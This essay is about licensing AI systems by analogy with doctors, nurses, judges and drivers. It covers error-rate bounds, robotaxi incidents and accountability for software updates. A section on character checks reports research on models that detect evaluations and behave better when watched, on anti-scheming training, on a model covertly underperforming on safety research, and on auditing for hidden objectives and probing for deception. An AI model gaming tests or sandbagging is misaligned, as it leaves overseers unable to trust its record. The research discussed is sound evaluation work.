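Suppose the physicians check all 250 patients and find no serious error. As with a perfect score on 300 night-ward situations, this only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 250 decisions without a serious error is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so statisticians call 1.2% the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

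| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,950 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,190 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |

One serious error among the 250 would raise the bound to about 1.9%.

A trial of this size can miss rare harms. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 5,000 renewals, the mistake has a 5% chance of appearing among the first 250 patients and a 22% chance among the first 1,250. Over 100,000 renewals, it would endanger about 20 people. At 10,000 renewals a month, it would happen about twice a month, and a physician who read a random tenth of the files would have only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of those two cases.

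The calculation also assumes that the supervised patients resemble later ones, that physicians recognise serious errors, and that the software stays the same. The first assumption is doubtful, since people who volunteer for an AI trial may be healthier or better at describing their symptoms than later patients. According to the policy memo, nobody knows how large this effect is.

A new doctor with 250 flawless renewals would have the same 1.2% upper bound on the error rate, but no hospital would worry, because the doctor's training and experience already make a high error rate unlikely. An authority that can't assume as much about a machine needs more evidence from the cases themselves, so the machine should need a longer probation than a person.

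### Learner drivers and robotaxis

Sivak and Schoettle, who wanted self-driving cars to take a licensing test, also asked in 2015 whether the cars should have graduated licences. Many places give these licences to teenagers, who drive at first with an adult and then alone, but not late at night or with several friends. The restrictions end once the teenager has had time to learn. Sivak and Schoettle concluded that this reasoning doesn't apply to a self-driving car, because a month of daytime driving doesn't prepare fixed software to drive at night.

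They allowed one exception, for a manufacturer that decided its cars should avoid certain conditions until it had better sensors or software. The restriction would then match a known limit of the machine and end when engineers had removed that limit.

Scott Masten and colleagues (2011) compared American states and found that stronger graduated licensing schemes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping beginners out of dangerous situations, and the schemes may only have postponed some of the danger. Keeping a machine off difficult roads protects people in the same way, whether or not the machine learns anything.

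Regulators have adopted stages for self-driving cars. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for offering the cars to the public. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had gone through all these stages when one of its cars was in a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

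Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a crash, but a human driver would probably have known that this crash was different. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

The average safety record of driverless cars is nonetheless very good. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo employees (Kusano et al., 2025) had found an 85% reduction over the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the reduction is too large to be explained by small choices in the method.

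Deaths are rarer, so they take much longer to measure. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. If a fleet drove 127 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 3 ÷ 1.27, or about 2.4 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human average. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. However, robotaxis have driven a distance in a few years that would take one person thousands of years.

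### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and wait until the bus driver withdraws the arm. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it. The car behaved as though the stop arm were an ordinary stop sign, where a driver may go once the road is clear.

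Federal regulators opened an investigation in October. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses since the start of the school year. Five came after the company told the district it was updating the software. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars, which meant updating it rather than taking the cars off the road. The district reported more violations after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

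This is consistent with the crash figures, because a car that passes a bus without touching anyone adds another safe mile to the record. A regulator who looked only at crashes would have seen no problem. The cars could evidently drive near a bus without hitting anything, but they didn't treat the children as a reason to keep waiting, which is a failure of sensitivity to context. A probation has to count mistakes like this directly, as a driving examiner does, because waiting for them to injure someone would take too long and do too much harm.

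An officer in the district's police department said that 98% of drivers who get a ticket for passing a school bus never get another, while Waymo's system didn't seem to be learning. The comparison is a little unfair, since one driver meets few stopped buses in a year and the fleet meets many every school day, so a fleet that made the right decision 99% of the time would still get tickets. But the officer had noticed an important difference in how mistakes are corrected. A fine reaches the person who made the mistake, and that person usually knows at once what to do differently. Waymo's engineers had to work out why the software had failed and change it without breaking something else, and their first attempts were not enough.

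### Copies, updates and replays

A doctor who misunderstands a drug interaction puts their own patients at risk, and a colleague may notice. If Doctronic's AI makes the same mistake, every patient in the state who takes that combination of drugs gets the same bad decision. An error rate of one in 5,000 could therefore mean that the AI is nearly always right for most people and always wrong for a small group. Testing it on another 10,000 patients who take ordinary blood pressure tablets would reveal nothing about that group, so a regulator needs to know which kinds of patient the trial has covered as well as how many.

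Copying also makes machines faster to correct and test. A hospital that learns from one trainee's mistake still has to teach the others, but a company can correct its whole fleet overnight. It can also run a trial on a thousand copies at once and collect in a week as many cases as one trainee would see in decades. But adding copies doesn't make the effects of a treatment appear sooner. If a drug damages the kidneys over six months, the trial will still take six months to show it.

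Evidence from a trial may no longer apply once the system is updated. After physicians called some of the AI's referrals overcautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This is a sensible use of feedback, but the extra approvals would be the borderline cases that the cautious version had passed to a doctor, so a clean record from that version isn't evidence about them. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of a similar problem, in which vendors change a tool after adoption and the changes get less scrutiny than the tool first received.

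Suppose Doctronic treats its 1,250 supervised patients without a serious error but uses five versions of the software, each for 250 patients. If nobody can show that the versions behave alike, the upper bound on the current version's serious error rate is 1.2%, not 0.24%. Human trainees also change, but gradually and mostly for the better. Learning about a new drug doesn't usually make a doctor worse at treating asthma.

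Replaying old cases recovers some of the lost evidence. Doctronic has to log every decision, so it could run the new version on all 1,250 earlier cases and have physicians review only the decisions that changed. A hospital can't have a doctor decide past cases again as if for the first time. If the new version decides 1,240 cases the same way, most of the old evidence still applies, and physicians would need to review only the other ten.

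A recording only shows how people responded to the old version, though. If the new version asks a patient about dizziness and the old one didn't, the log won't contain the patient's answer. Similarly, if a recorded driver slowed down to let a robotaxi through, the recording can't show how the driver would have reacted if the robotaxi had waited. Engineers can simulate the missing reactions, but the result then depends on how well they have simulated people. A company can also run the new version silently beside the old one on live cases and compare their decisions before letting the new one act.

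### Dynamic certification

Utah's officials are already considering a permanent route for machines. In slides for the medical board, they suggest a "digital residency" under state monitoring. Federal regulators would evaluate the AI's training beforehand, and the licensing division would take enforcement action afterwards. The officials also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals for trials. A residency of fixed length would have the weakness that Sivak and Schoettle identified, because software doesn't learn merely from the passage of time.

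In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr, David Danks and Ufuk Topcu proposed certifying machines throughout their lives instead of approving them once at the end of testing, because nobody can fully specify in advance the conditions a machine will meet on a public road. A regulator would first approve a few uses, in particular contexts, that designers have analysed and tested well. Data from those uses would improve the designers' models of how the machine behaves, and the regulator would widen, narrow or withdraw the approval as the evidence changed.

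For a robotaxi, the first approval might cover carrying passengers on dry city streets in daylight. Rain, night and motorways would each need separate evidence. After the first reports from Austin, a regulator could have withdrawn approval for streets near schools at the times when buses run, without restricting the rest of the service. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving at those times until the company had fixed the problem, but Waymo declined. Utah's proposal to take only flecainide off Doctronic's list of drugs is a small example of the same idea.

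Dynamic certification handles updates better than a fixed probation, because a new version can keep its approval in contexts where replayed cases give the same results and lose it in the others. However, the regulator must name each context and the machine must detect it. Few people would have thought to list a stopped school bus as a separate context before September 2025, because any competent driver treats it as part of ordinary driving.

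It also needs far more data than a single approval does. If Doctronic's first 250 patients fell evenly into nine classes of drug, each class would have about 28, and even with no errors in a class, the upper bound on its error rate would be roughly 10%. A regulator can lower that bound by assuming that the AI's skill with blood pressure tablets carries over to antidepressants. For a machine, somebody would have to test that assumption, for instance by checking whether the versions that did best on one also did best on the other.

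## Character checks, and whether behaviour under observation lasts

A licensing authority needs some reason to expect that good behaviour will continue once supervision eases or ends. Doctronic's physicians are due to move from checking every renewal to checking a sample, and a trainee nurse will one day work nights unsupervised. For human candidates, the authority relies partly on character checks. It looks at criminal records, past discipline and the opinions of people who know the candidate, and takes a clean history as a sign that the nurse will count the morphine honestly and own up to a mistake nobody else has noticed.

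An examiner cannot directly test how a nurse behaves unobserved, because the nurse knows the examiner is there. Professions use character checks as a substitute.

### What the authorities ask

Pilots get the lightest character check. An American airline captain must "be of good moral character", a phrase that the eCFR's *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements* does not define. According to FAA guidance reproduced in the notes to the podcast episode *Good Moral Character*, the inspector must ask whether the applicant has a felony conviction, and should look further into any that the applicant admits. The question will mostly identify applicants who have already been convicted and are honest about it.

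British nurses declare their own good character, and their university supports the declaration. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) considers a person's character good if it leaves them capable of safe and effective practice. The NMC's *Guidance on health and character* (2024) requires applicants to disclose convictions, apart from some old ones, and any finding against them by another regulator. Officials then consider how long ago the incident happened, how old the applicant was, whether it was isolated and whether it had anything to do with nursing. Applicants also declare good health, and those with a long-term illness count as healthy if they can practise safely, with adjustments if necessary.

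If a student tells the NMC about a police caution, officials check whether the student also told the university, and take any failure to do so into account. The check tests honesty about something embarrassing, which is close to the quality that matters on a night shift. But it works only on students who have something to disclose and eventually disclose it. Nurses renewing their registration make the declarations again and don't have to collect any evidence, according to the NMC's *Health and character*.

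For judges in England and Wales, the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Good character guidance 2024* (2024) adopts "a very wide interpretation" of good character, covering present circumstances as well as past conduct. The commission bases its approach on the need to maintain public confidence in judges, according to Counsel's *The good judge (2)*. That purpose differs from predicting how a judge will behave. A ten-year-old tax penalty may not predict how a judge will treat a witness, but litigants might still object to a judge who had cheated on tax.

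The Judicial Appointments Commission also consults people who know the candidates. *Judicial Appointments in England and Wales* (2026) lists assessors the candidates nominate and, for some posts, a statutory consultee, typically a senior judge. The commission's *Statutory consultation candidate guidance* allows its chair and the relevant authority to agree to skip the statutory consultation. One factor in that decision is whether the consultees are likely to know anything useful about a significant proportion of the candidates.

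Candidates usually nominate referees who are likely to support them, and a senior judge may know only the candidates who have appeared in certain courts. England once relied heavily on senior judges' knowledge of candidates, through "secret soundings" and a "tap on the shoulder". The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 ended that system, according to Counsel's *The new judicial skills abilities framework*.

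### What a medical student's record predicts

The best-known evidence that such records are worth having comes from medicine. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 doctors whom American medical boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003 with 469 whom no board had disciplined. Both groups had graduated from the same three medical schools, in about the same years. People who didn't know which doctors had been disciplined searched their student files for signs of unprofessional behaviour, such as missing clinics or refusing to accept criticism.

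They found it in the files of 39% of the disciplined doctors and 19% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for sex, specialty, admission test scores and failed courses, the odds of later discipline were about three times as high for students with such a record (odds ratio 3.0, uncertainty range 1.9 to 4.8). Admission scores and grades were much weaker predictors. Severe irresponsibility was the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 8.5, but only 24 doctors in the study had shown it as students, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 40.

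Most students with a bad record are not disciplined later as doctors. LeBlanc (2007), in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, pointed out that a sizeable proportion of students may behave unprofessionally and never face a medical board. American boards were disciplining about 0.3% of doctors a year. If that meant 3% of graduates faced discipline within ten years, 30 out of 1,000 would be disciplined. The study's percentages imply that about 12 of those 30 would have had a bad student record, as would about 186 of the other 970. A board that refused a licence to everyone with such a record would therefore turn away about 198 people, including 12 who would have been disciplined, and would still license the other 18.

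The boards had also disciplined these doctors mainly for misconduct. The researchers classed at least 74% of the violations as unprofessional behaviour, including drug and alcohol use, crime and fraud, and only 6% as incompetence or impairment. The study is good evidence that earlier conduct predicts later conduct, but much weaker evidence about clinical judgement.

Later research has found similar results. In *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency*, Krupat, Dienstag and Padrino (2020) compared graduates who had appeared before a medical school's review board over their professionalism with matched controls. Those who had appeared before the board were more likely to need remediation or counselling as trainees, and to be sued or sanctioned in practice. In *Performance during Internal Medicine Residency Training*, Papadakis's group found that trainee doctors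 with a low rating for professionalism had 1.7 times the risk of later discipline, according to HealthDay.

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* argues that boards should make applicants report any discipline at medical school and sign a waiver so that the board can verify it. Boards could then watch the doctors who had been disciplined more closely. This is a better use of the information than refusing them licences, because refusal would exclude many harmless doctors.

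### Rating a judge's temperament

The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of American lawyers, considers reputation when it formally rates people nominated as federal judges. Its *Standing Committee on the Federal Judiciary* (2009) describes how 15 lawyers rate nominees on integrity, professional competence and temperament. Integrity covers character, reputation among lawyers, and diligence. The committee counts judgement as part of competence. Temperament includes patience, open-mindedness and freedom from bias.

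One committee member reads the nominee's writings and interviews judges, colleagues and opposing lawyers in confidence. Opposing lawyers are unusually good referees because they have seen the nominee under pressure and the nominee didn't choose them. The committee disregards anonymous comments and any criticism it can't put to the nominee in substance without exposing the critic. Members then vote to rate the nominee "well qualified", "qualified" or "not qualified".

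The political scientist Maya Sen found that higher courts reversed judges with low ratings no more often than judges with high ones (*How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates*, 2014). Among 1,770 nominations to district courts between 1960 and 2012, black nominees were 42 percentage points less likely to get a high rating than white nominees with similar education and experience. Women were 19 points less likely than comparable men, according to the University of Rochester's *Women, minority judicial nominees receive lower ratings*.

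The comparison of reversals has two problems. Nominees rated "not qualified" were 35 percentage points less likely to be confirmed, so those who did become judges may have been better than their ratings suggested. Reversal may also be a poor measure of a judge. *Is Justice Really Blind?* (Sen, 2014) found that higher courts reversed black district judges up to ten percentage points more often than white ones, even after accounting for experience, education and ABA ratings. If that gap reflects bias on the higher courts, a low reversal rate partly reflects the judge's race. The ABA's ratings might still predict some quality that reversals don't capture, but they would still lack evidence in their favour.

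Sen found that party had no effect on district court ratings, but researchers who studied the appeal courts often found that it did. *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a note in the Texas Law Review, concludes that published research has largely supported Republican suspicions of bias. In *How You Rate Depends on Who Investigates*, Sieja (2023) looked at the party of the committee member who led each investigation. Democratic nominees had the best chance of the top rating when a fellow Democrat investigated them. The investigator's party made no difference to Republican nominees in the data as a whole, though in some matched comparisons nominees of both parties benefited about equally from an investigator of their own party. A rating that depends on who conducts the interviews is unreliable.

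In May 2025, the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, cut off much of the committee's information. She told the ABA that its ratings favoured Democratic nominees, and that nominees would no longer release their bar records to it, answer its questionnaires or sit for its interviews (Bondi, 2025). The ABA's president replied that the Justice Department had never blocked access in this way in 72 years (Bay, 2025). The committee went on rating nominees, but by February 2026 the Senate had confirmed 15 of the 22 it had rated "not qualified" since 1989, according to Ballotpedia's *ABA ratings during the Trump administration*.

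A dispute in December 2026 shows how hard it is to settle a question of character. The ABA committee unanimously rated a Texas Supreme Court justice "not qualified" on temperament, citing an alleged altercation (Persky, 2026, *Judicial candidate receives 'not qualified' rating by ABA committee, citing alleged altercation*). Republican and Democratic Senate staff interviewed people jointly, but the Republican chair's office called the allegations false and Democratic staff disputed that conclusion (McNeil, 2026, *Judiciary Committee Democrats dispute Grassley's characterization of findings on judicial nominee*). The nomination then advanced by 12 votes to 10 (ABA Journal, 2026, *Trump federal court nominee rated 'not qualified' by ABA committee advances*).

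### Character rules as a way to exclude

Sen's figures are consistent with an old complaint that "good character" is so vague that selectors can use it to reject people they dislike. American bar associations tightened their character screening in the 1920s and 1930s. In *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, the legal scholar Deborah Rhode (1985) traced part of the motive to prejudice against Jewish and immigrant lawyers. In the 1950s New Mexico refused to let Rudolph Schware take its bar examination, partly because he had belonged to the Communist Party as a young man. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1957. In another case decided the same day, Justice Hugo Black wrote that such a vague requirement could be "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial" of the right to practise law.

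Defenders of character rules can reply that the remedy is a narrower rule, not the end of checks, because no regulator could knowingly license a nurse who had robbed her patients. The NMC asks about particular events, weighs their connection with nursing, lets most minor offences lapse and allows the applicant to explain. Asking about events gives her a specific claim to dispute, such as that she missed four clinics, instead of a feeling that she isn't quite the right sort, which she couldn't dispute.

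This is a good reply to complaints about the wording of the rules, but it doesn't deal with bias in the records. Papadakis and colleagues relied largely on what teachers had written in student files, and a teacher may record one student's rudeness and forgive another's. Criminal records likewise depend on whom the police choose to stop.

### Traits and situations

All these checks depend on people behaving consistently enough across settings for their past conduct to predict what they will do when no one is watching. Psychologists have argued for nearly a century about whether people are that consistent.

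In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one test often behaved honestly in another, and the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.23. Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that personality measures seldom correlated above 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation.

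Situations can strongly affect whether people help others. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 theology students to give a talk in another building, some of them on the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The philosopher John Doris later used such findings to argue that few people have the dependable virtues that Aristotle described.

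Defenders of traits, such as Seymour Epstein (1979), replied that a single act measures a person poorly, just as a single question would in an exam. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if two single tests of honesty correlate at 0.23, the average of nine tests has a reliability of 9 × 0.23 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.23), or 0.73. Papadakis's results fit this well. One or two mentions of irresponsibility in a student's file predicted nothing after adjustment, whereas three or more were associated with the odds ratio of 8.5.

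Mischel later took a middle position. With Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright (1994), he analysed records of children's behaviour at a summer camp and found that many children were consistent within a type of situation. One child might regularly turn aggressive when warned by an adult, and another when teased by other children. If adults are similar, a reference is most useful when the referee has seen the candidate in conditions like those of the job. For a night nurse, the sister in charge of a night ward is therefore a better referee than a neighbour.

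Working unobserved is one such condition, and it affects licensed professionals too. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically tracked the use of hand-cleaning dispensers at a Toronto hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) studied unannounced inspections of American hospitals. In major teaching hospitals, 5.9% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 6.4% of those admitted in the weeks before and after.

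These health workers had passed every character check, yet they cleaned their hands less often when the auditor left. The change was limited, though, and nearly all their patients survived. Years of working under supervision leave people with habits, and those habits probably explain much of the behaviour that licensing attributes to character.

### Machines that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when it is being tested, even though it has no reputation to protect. A test seldom looks exactly like real work, and the model can respond to hints such as a suspiciously tidy patient history or a scenario in which every clue points towards a temptation.

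In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. The models in the study are now more than a year old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at this.

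A model sometimes behaves better when it recognises a test, which makes the test a less reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding important information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers increased this awareness, covert actions became rarer, and when they reduced it, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the model thinking it was being tested.

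Anthropic reported a similar result in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

A licensing test could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it classifies as real work, and in none of those it classifies as tests. It recognises 80% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real work for a test. The examiner will see misbehaviour in 1% of cases (a fifth of 5%), while users will see it in 4.5% (nine-tenths of 5%). Running 30,000 tests instead of 300 would make the examiner's estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 1%.

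The Toronto hospital measured a similar gap among its staff by counting what they did when no auditor was there. An authority can do the same with a machine by checking random samples of its real work. It can also build tests from records of real cases, which should contain fewer hints that the machine is being tested. Neither method helps much with rare emergencies that the machine hasn't yet met in real work, so the authority still depends on staged tests for those.

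### Training that carries over, and training that doesn't

Parents who teach a child not to cheat at cards hope the child will also be honest in exams and on tax returns. Developers likewise hope alignment training will make a model behave as they intend, even in situations the training didn't cover.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic described training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although advising someone else is a very different task. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

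That last finding suggests that coaching can spoil a character test for machines too, so an authority needs to know what a model trained on before interpreting a good score.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's group showed that training can carry over, which is compatible with Lindsey's warning that it often doesn't. Regulators should give Lindsey's warning more weight, partly because it is awkward for a developer's employee to admit. They can't assume good behaviour will carry over, so they have to ask for evidence about each model.

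*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some work when the task was presented as safety research, without disclosing it. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of those cases.

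A nurse who had doubts about a procedure and quietly did it badly would get a terrible reference, even if her doubts were sound. The model's behaviour varied with the kind of situation, like that of the children at Mischel's summer camp. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such variation, so anyone who relied on its good record to judge the new model would have been misled.

### What could serve as a machine's reference

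Nurses declare their own good character, and the declaration is worth something because a nurse could lose her career for lying and the police may hold records that expose her. Any competent language model would write an excellent declaration if an authority asked for one, but it wouldn't face those risks, so evidence of a machine's character has to come from elsewhere.

Records of incidents in real use are the nearest equivalent to a criminal record. They are specific, and because they describe real work, they avoid much of the difficulty with tests. But they often depend on the company to report honestly. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise sent federal regulators a report that left out the dragging. In 2024 the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Incident records also miss problems that nobody notices,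 which would have included most of GPT-6 Astra's poor work. For now, an authority can treat a bad record as strong evidence of a problem, but how much a clean record shows depends on how good the monitoring was.

An outside audit is more like the ABA's investigation of a nominee. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published such an audit, reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (acting on aims their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of their training or the company's safeguards. Similarly, a referee might be right that a trainee can be left near the drug cupboard because he can't work out how to open it, but the hospital would want a new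 reference once he had learned.

METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. It had seen examples, left out of the public version of the report, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an auditor would conclude from the public version alone.

An experiment supports the case for wide access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. An authority should therefore give little weight to an audit by someone who could only question the machine, just as the ABA's ratings deserve less weight now that nominees won't give it interviews or records.

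Researchers can examine a model's internal workings directly, which has no equivalent in human licensing. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector to recognise deception from the internal activity of a Llama model. When they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests. Even so, they did not yet consider it a robust defence.

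The arithmetic is similar to that for the medical students. If a machine gives 100,000 honest replies and 20 deceptive ones, the detector will raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 19 or 20 of the deceptions, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. It may also miss kinds of deception unlike those in the researchers' tests. An authority shouldn't grant or refuse a licence on such evidence yet, but a hospital could already use the alarms to choose which replies a person should read.

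## Who would hold a machine's licence and who would answer for its decisions

Entry checks always let through some people who later make serious mistakes. A licence must therefore also allow an authority to act after something has gone wrong, by questioning the holder, imposing conditions, or suspending or permanently revoking the licence.

Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital in 2011 after Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee doctor treating him, failed to recognise how ill he was. A jury convicted her of manslaughter in 2015. Two years later a tribunal weighed her errors against the hospital's, which included a computer failure that had delayed blood results, and suspended her for a year. The General Medical Council wanted her struck off and the High Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August 2018. Doctors still argue about the case, but it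 was always clear that the licence at stake was Bawa-Garba's.

### An update at midnight

Suppose a rural clinic uses an AI system to advise patients when no doctor is available. A large developer built the underlying model, and a smaller health company adapted it and runs the service. This arrangement is common. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that one company may build a model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins, without clear regulatory accountability.

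At midnight the health company installs an update meant to send fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. In the morning a man of 58 reports a burning feeling in his chest after carrying logs. The old version would have sent him to hospital, but the new one suggests an antacid, and he has a heart attack that afternoon.

| Who or what holds the licence | What happens to it at midnight | Who answers for the heart attack |
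|---|---|---|
| The model version | The new version has no licence until someone tests it | Whoever put an unlicensed version into use |
| A defined function, such as advising on chest pain | It continues, unless its terms require a new test | Nobody, unless a separate rule names someone |
| The health company | It continues | The company |
| The clinic | It continues, unless the clinic had to check the update first | The clinic, which may then claim against the company |

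### Licensing the model

The best-known proposal, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025), suggested licensing generative AI models much as states license clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but the paper argued that this approach doesn't suit generative models, which can be used for almost anything. Penn LDI reprints the paper's table of parallels with clinician licensing, condensed here.

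| Part of licensing | Clinician | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national examinations and supervised training | Tests of set competencies, then a supervised pilot in an accredited centre |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of independence | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Local permission | A hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | A hospital's AI committee grants privileges and can switch the model off |
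| Later checks | Continuing education and periodic tests | A yearly rerun of updated benchmarks, and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | A board can fine, suspend, strike off or order retraining | A board can order probation, a patch or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke |

The table covers nearly everything a medical board does, but it doesn't deal well with the midnight update, since the yearly rerun might come 11 months after the man's heart attack. Tying the licence to an exact version would solve this, because the new version would be unlicensed until someone had tested it. But then every security fix would need approval too, and the clinic would have to keep using software with a known fault while it waited.

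Investigators can run the man's case through the old and new versions, but they can't usefully discipline either. If the board revokes one version's licence, the company will install the next version, which may have the same fault.

Bressman and colleagues therefore also assign liability to people and organisations. When a licence is restricted or a function is risky, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable. Developers become liable as the machine gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. Advice on chest pain is high-risk, so the clinic and its supervising clinician would answer for a change that neither of them made. That might be fair if they could refuse or delay updates, since liability would give them a reason to demand tests. If they couldn't, the supervising clinician would be in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone",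 taking the blame for a system that other people controlled.

In an accompanying editorial, three editors of JAMA journals, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), called the proposal "a clever thought experiment". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* summarises the challenges they raised as defining who is responsible and ensuring regulators have enough expertise. Rittenberg was nonetheless enthusiastic, and *Should FDA require clinical licensure* (2026) quotes her calling the proposal "unique and new".

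The worry about expertise is serious because Bressman and colleagues would leave discipline to state medical boards, with a federal body to harmonise standards. A board of doctors can easily decide that a man with chest pain should have gone to hospital, but it may not know whether the company's patch has fixed the problem.

### Authorising a function

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, prefers to authorise particular functions. In June 2026 its delegates resolved that AI tools should work at the direction of the treating physician, according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), but also asked the association to study the licensure of autonomous AI. In October it published a framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. Healthcare Dive's *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that the framework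 contains four questions, which cover what tasks an agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable.

The framework uses "licensure" to mean authorising a system for a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The physician Azra Bihorac quotes the footnote that gives this definition in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The AMA adopted a policy on the point in November, and the answer in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* (2026) is "Not AI".

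A regulator that authorises each function separately can respond to the heart attack by stopping the system from advising on chest pain that afternoon, while letting it continue to renew prescriptions for eczema cream. But a function is a scope of practice with no licence holder to call to a hearing, so the AMA needs a separate rule about who answers for it.

It published one two weeks later. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reports that the document sets out how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions and failures involving clinical AI. Bihorac quotes it as dividing responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

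For the midnight update, this principle sensibly places most of the responsibility on the health company, which chose to make the change, knew what it was for and could have tested it. The clinic bears some if it had agreed to automatic updates, and a doctor who was asleep at home bears none. The principle would be harder to apply if the large developer had changed the underlying model without telling the health company, because the developer could have prevented the harm but might not have known that a clinic was using its model for chest pain.

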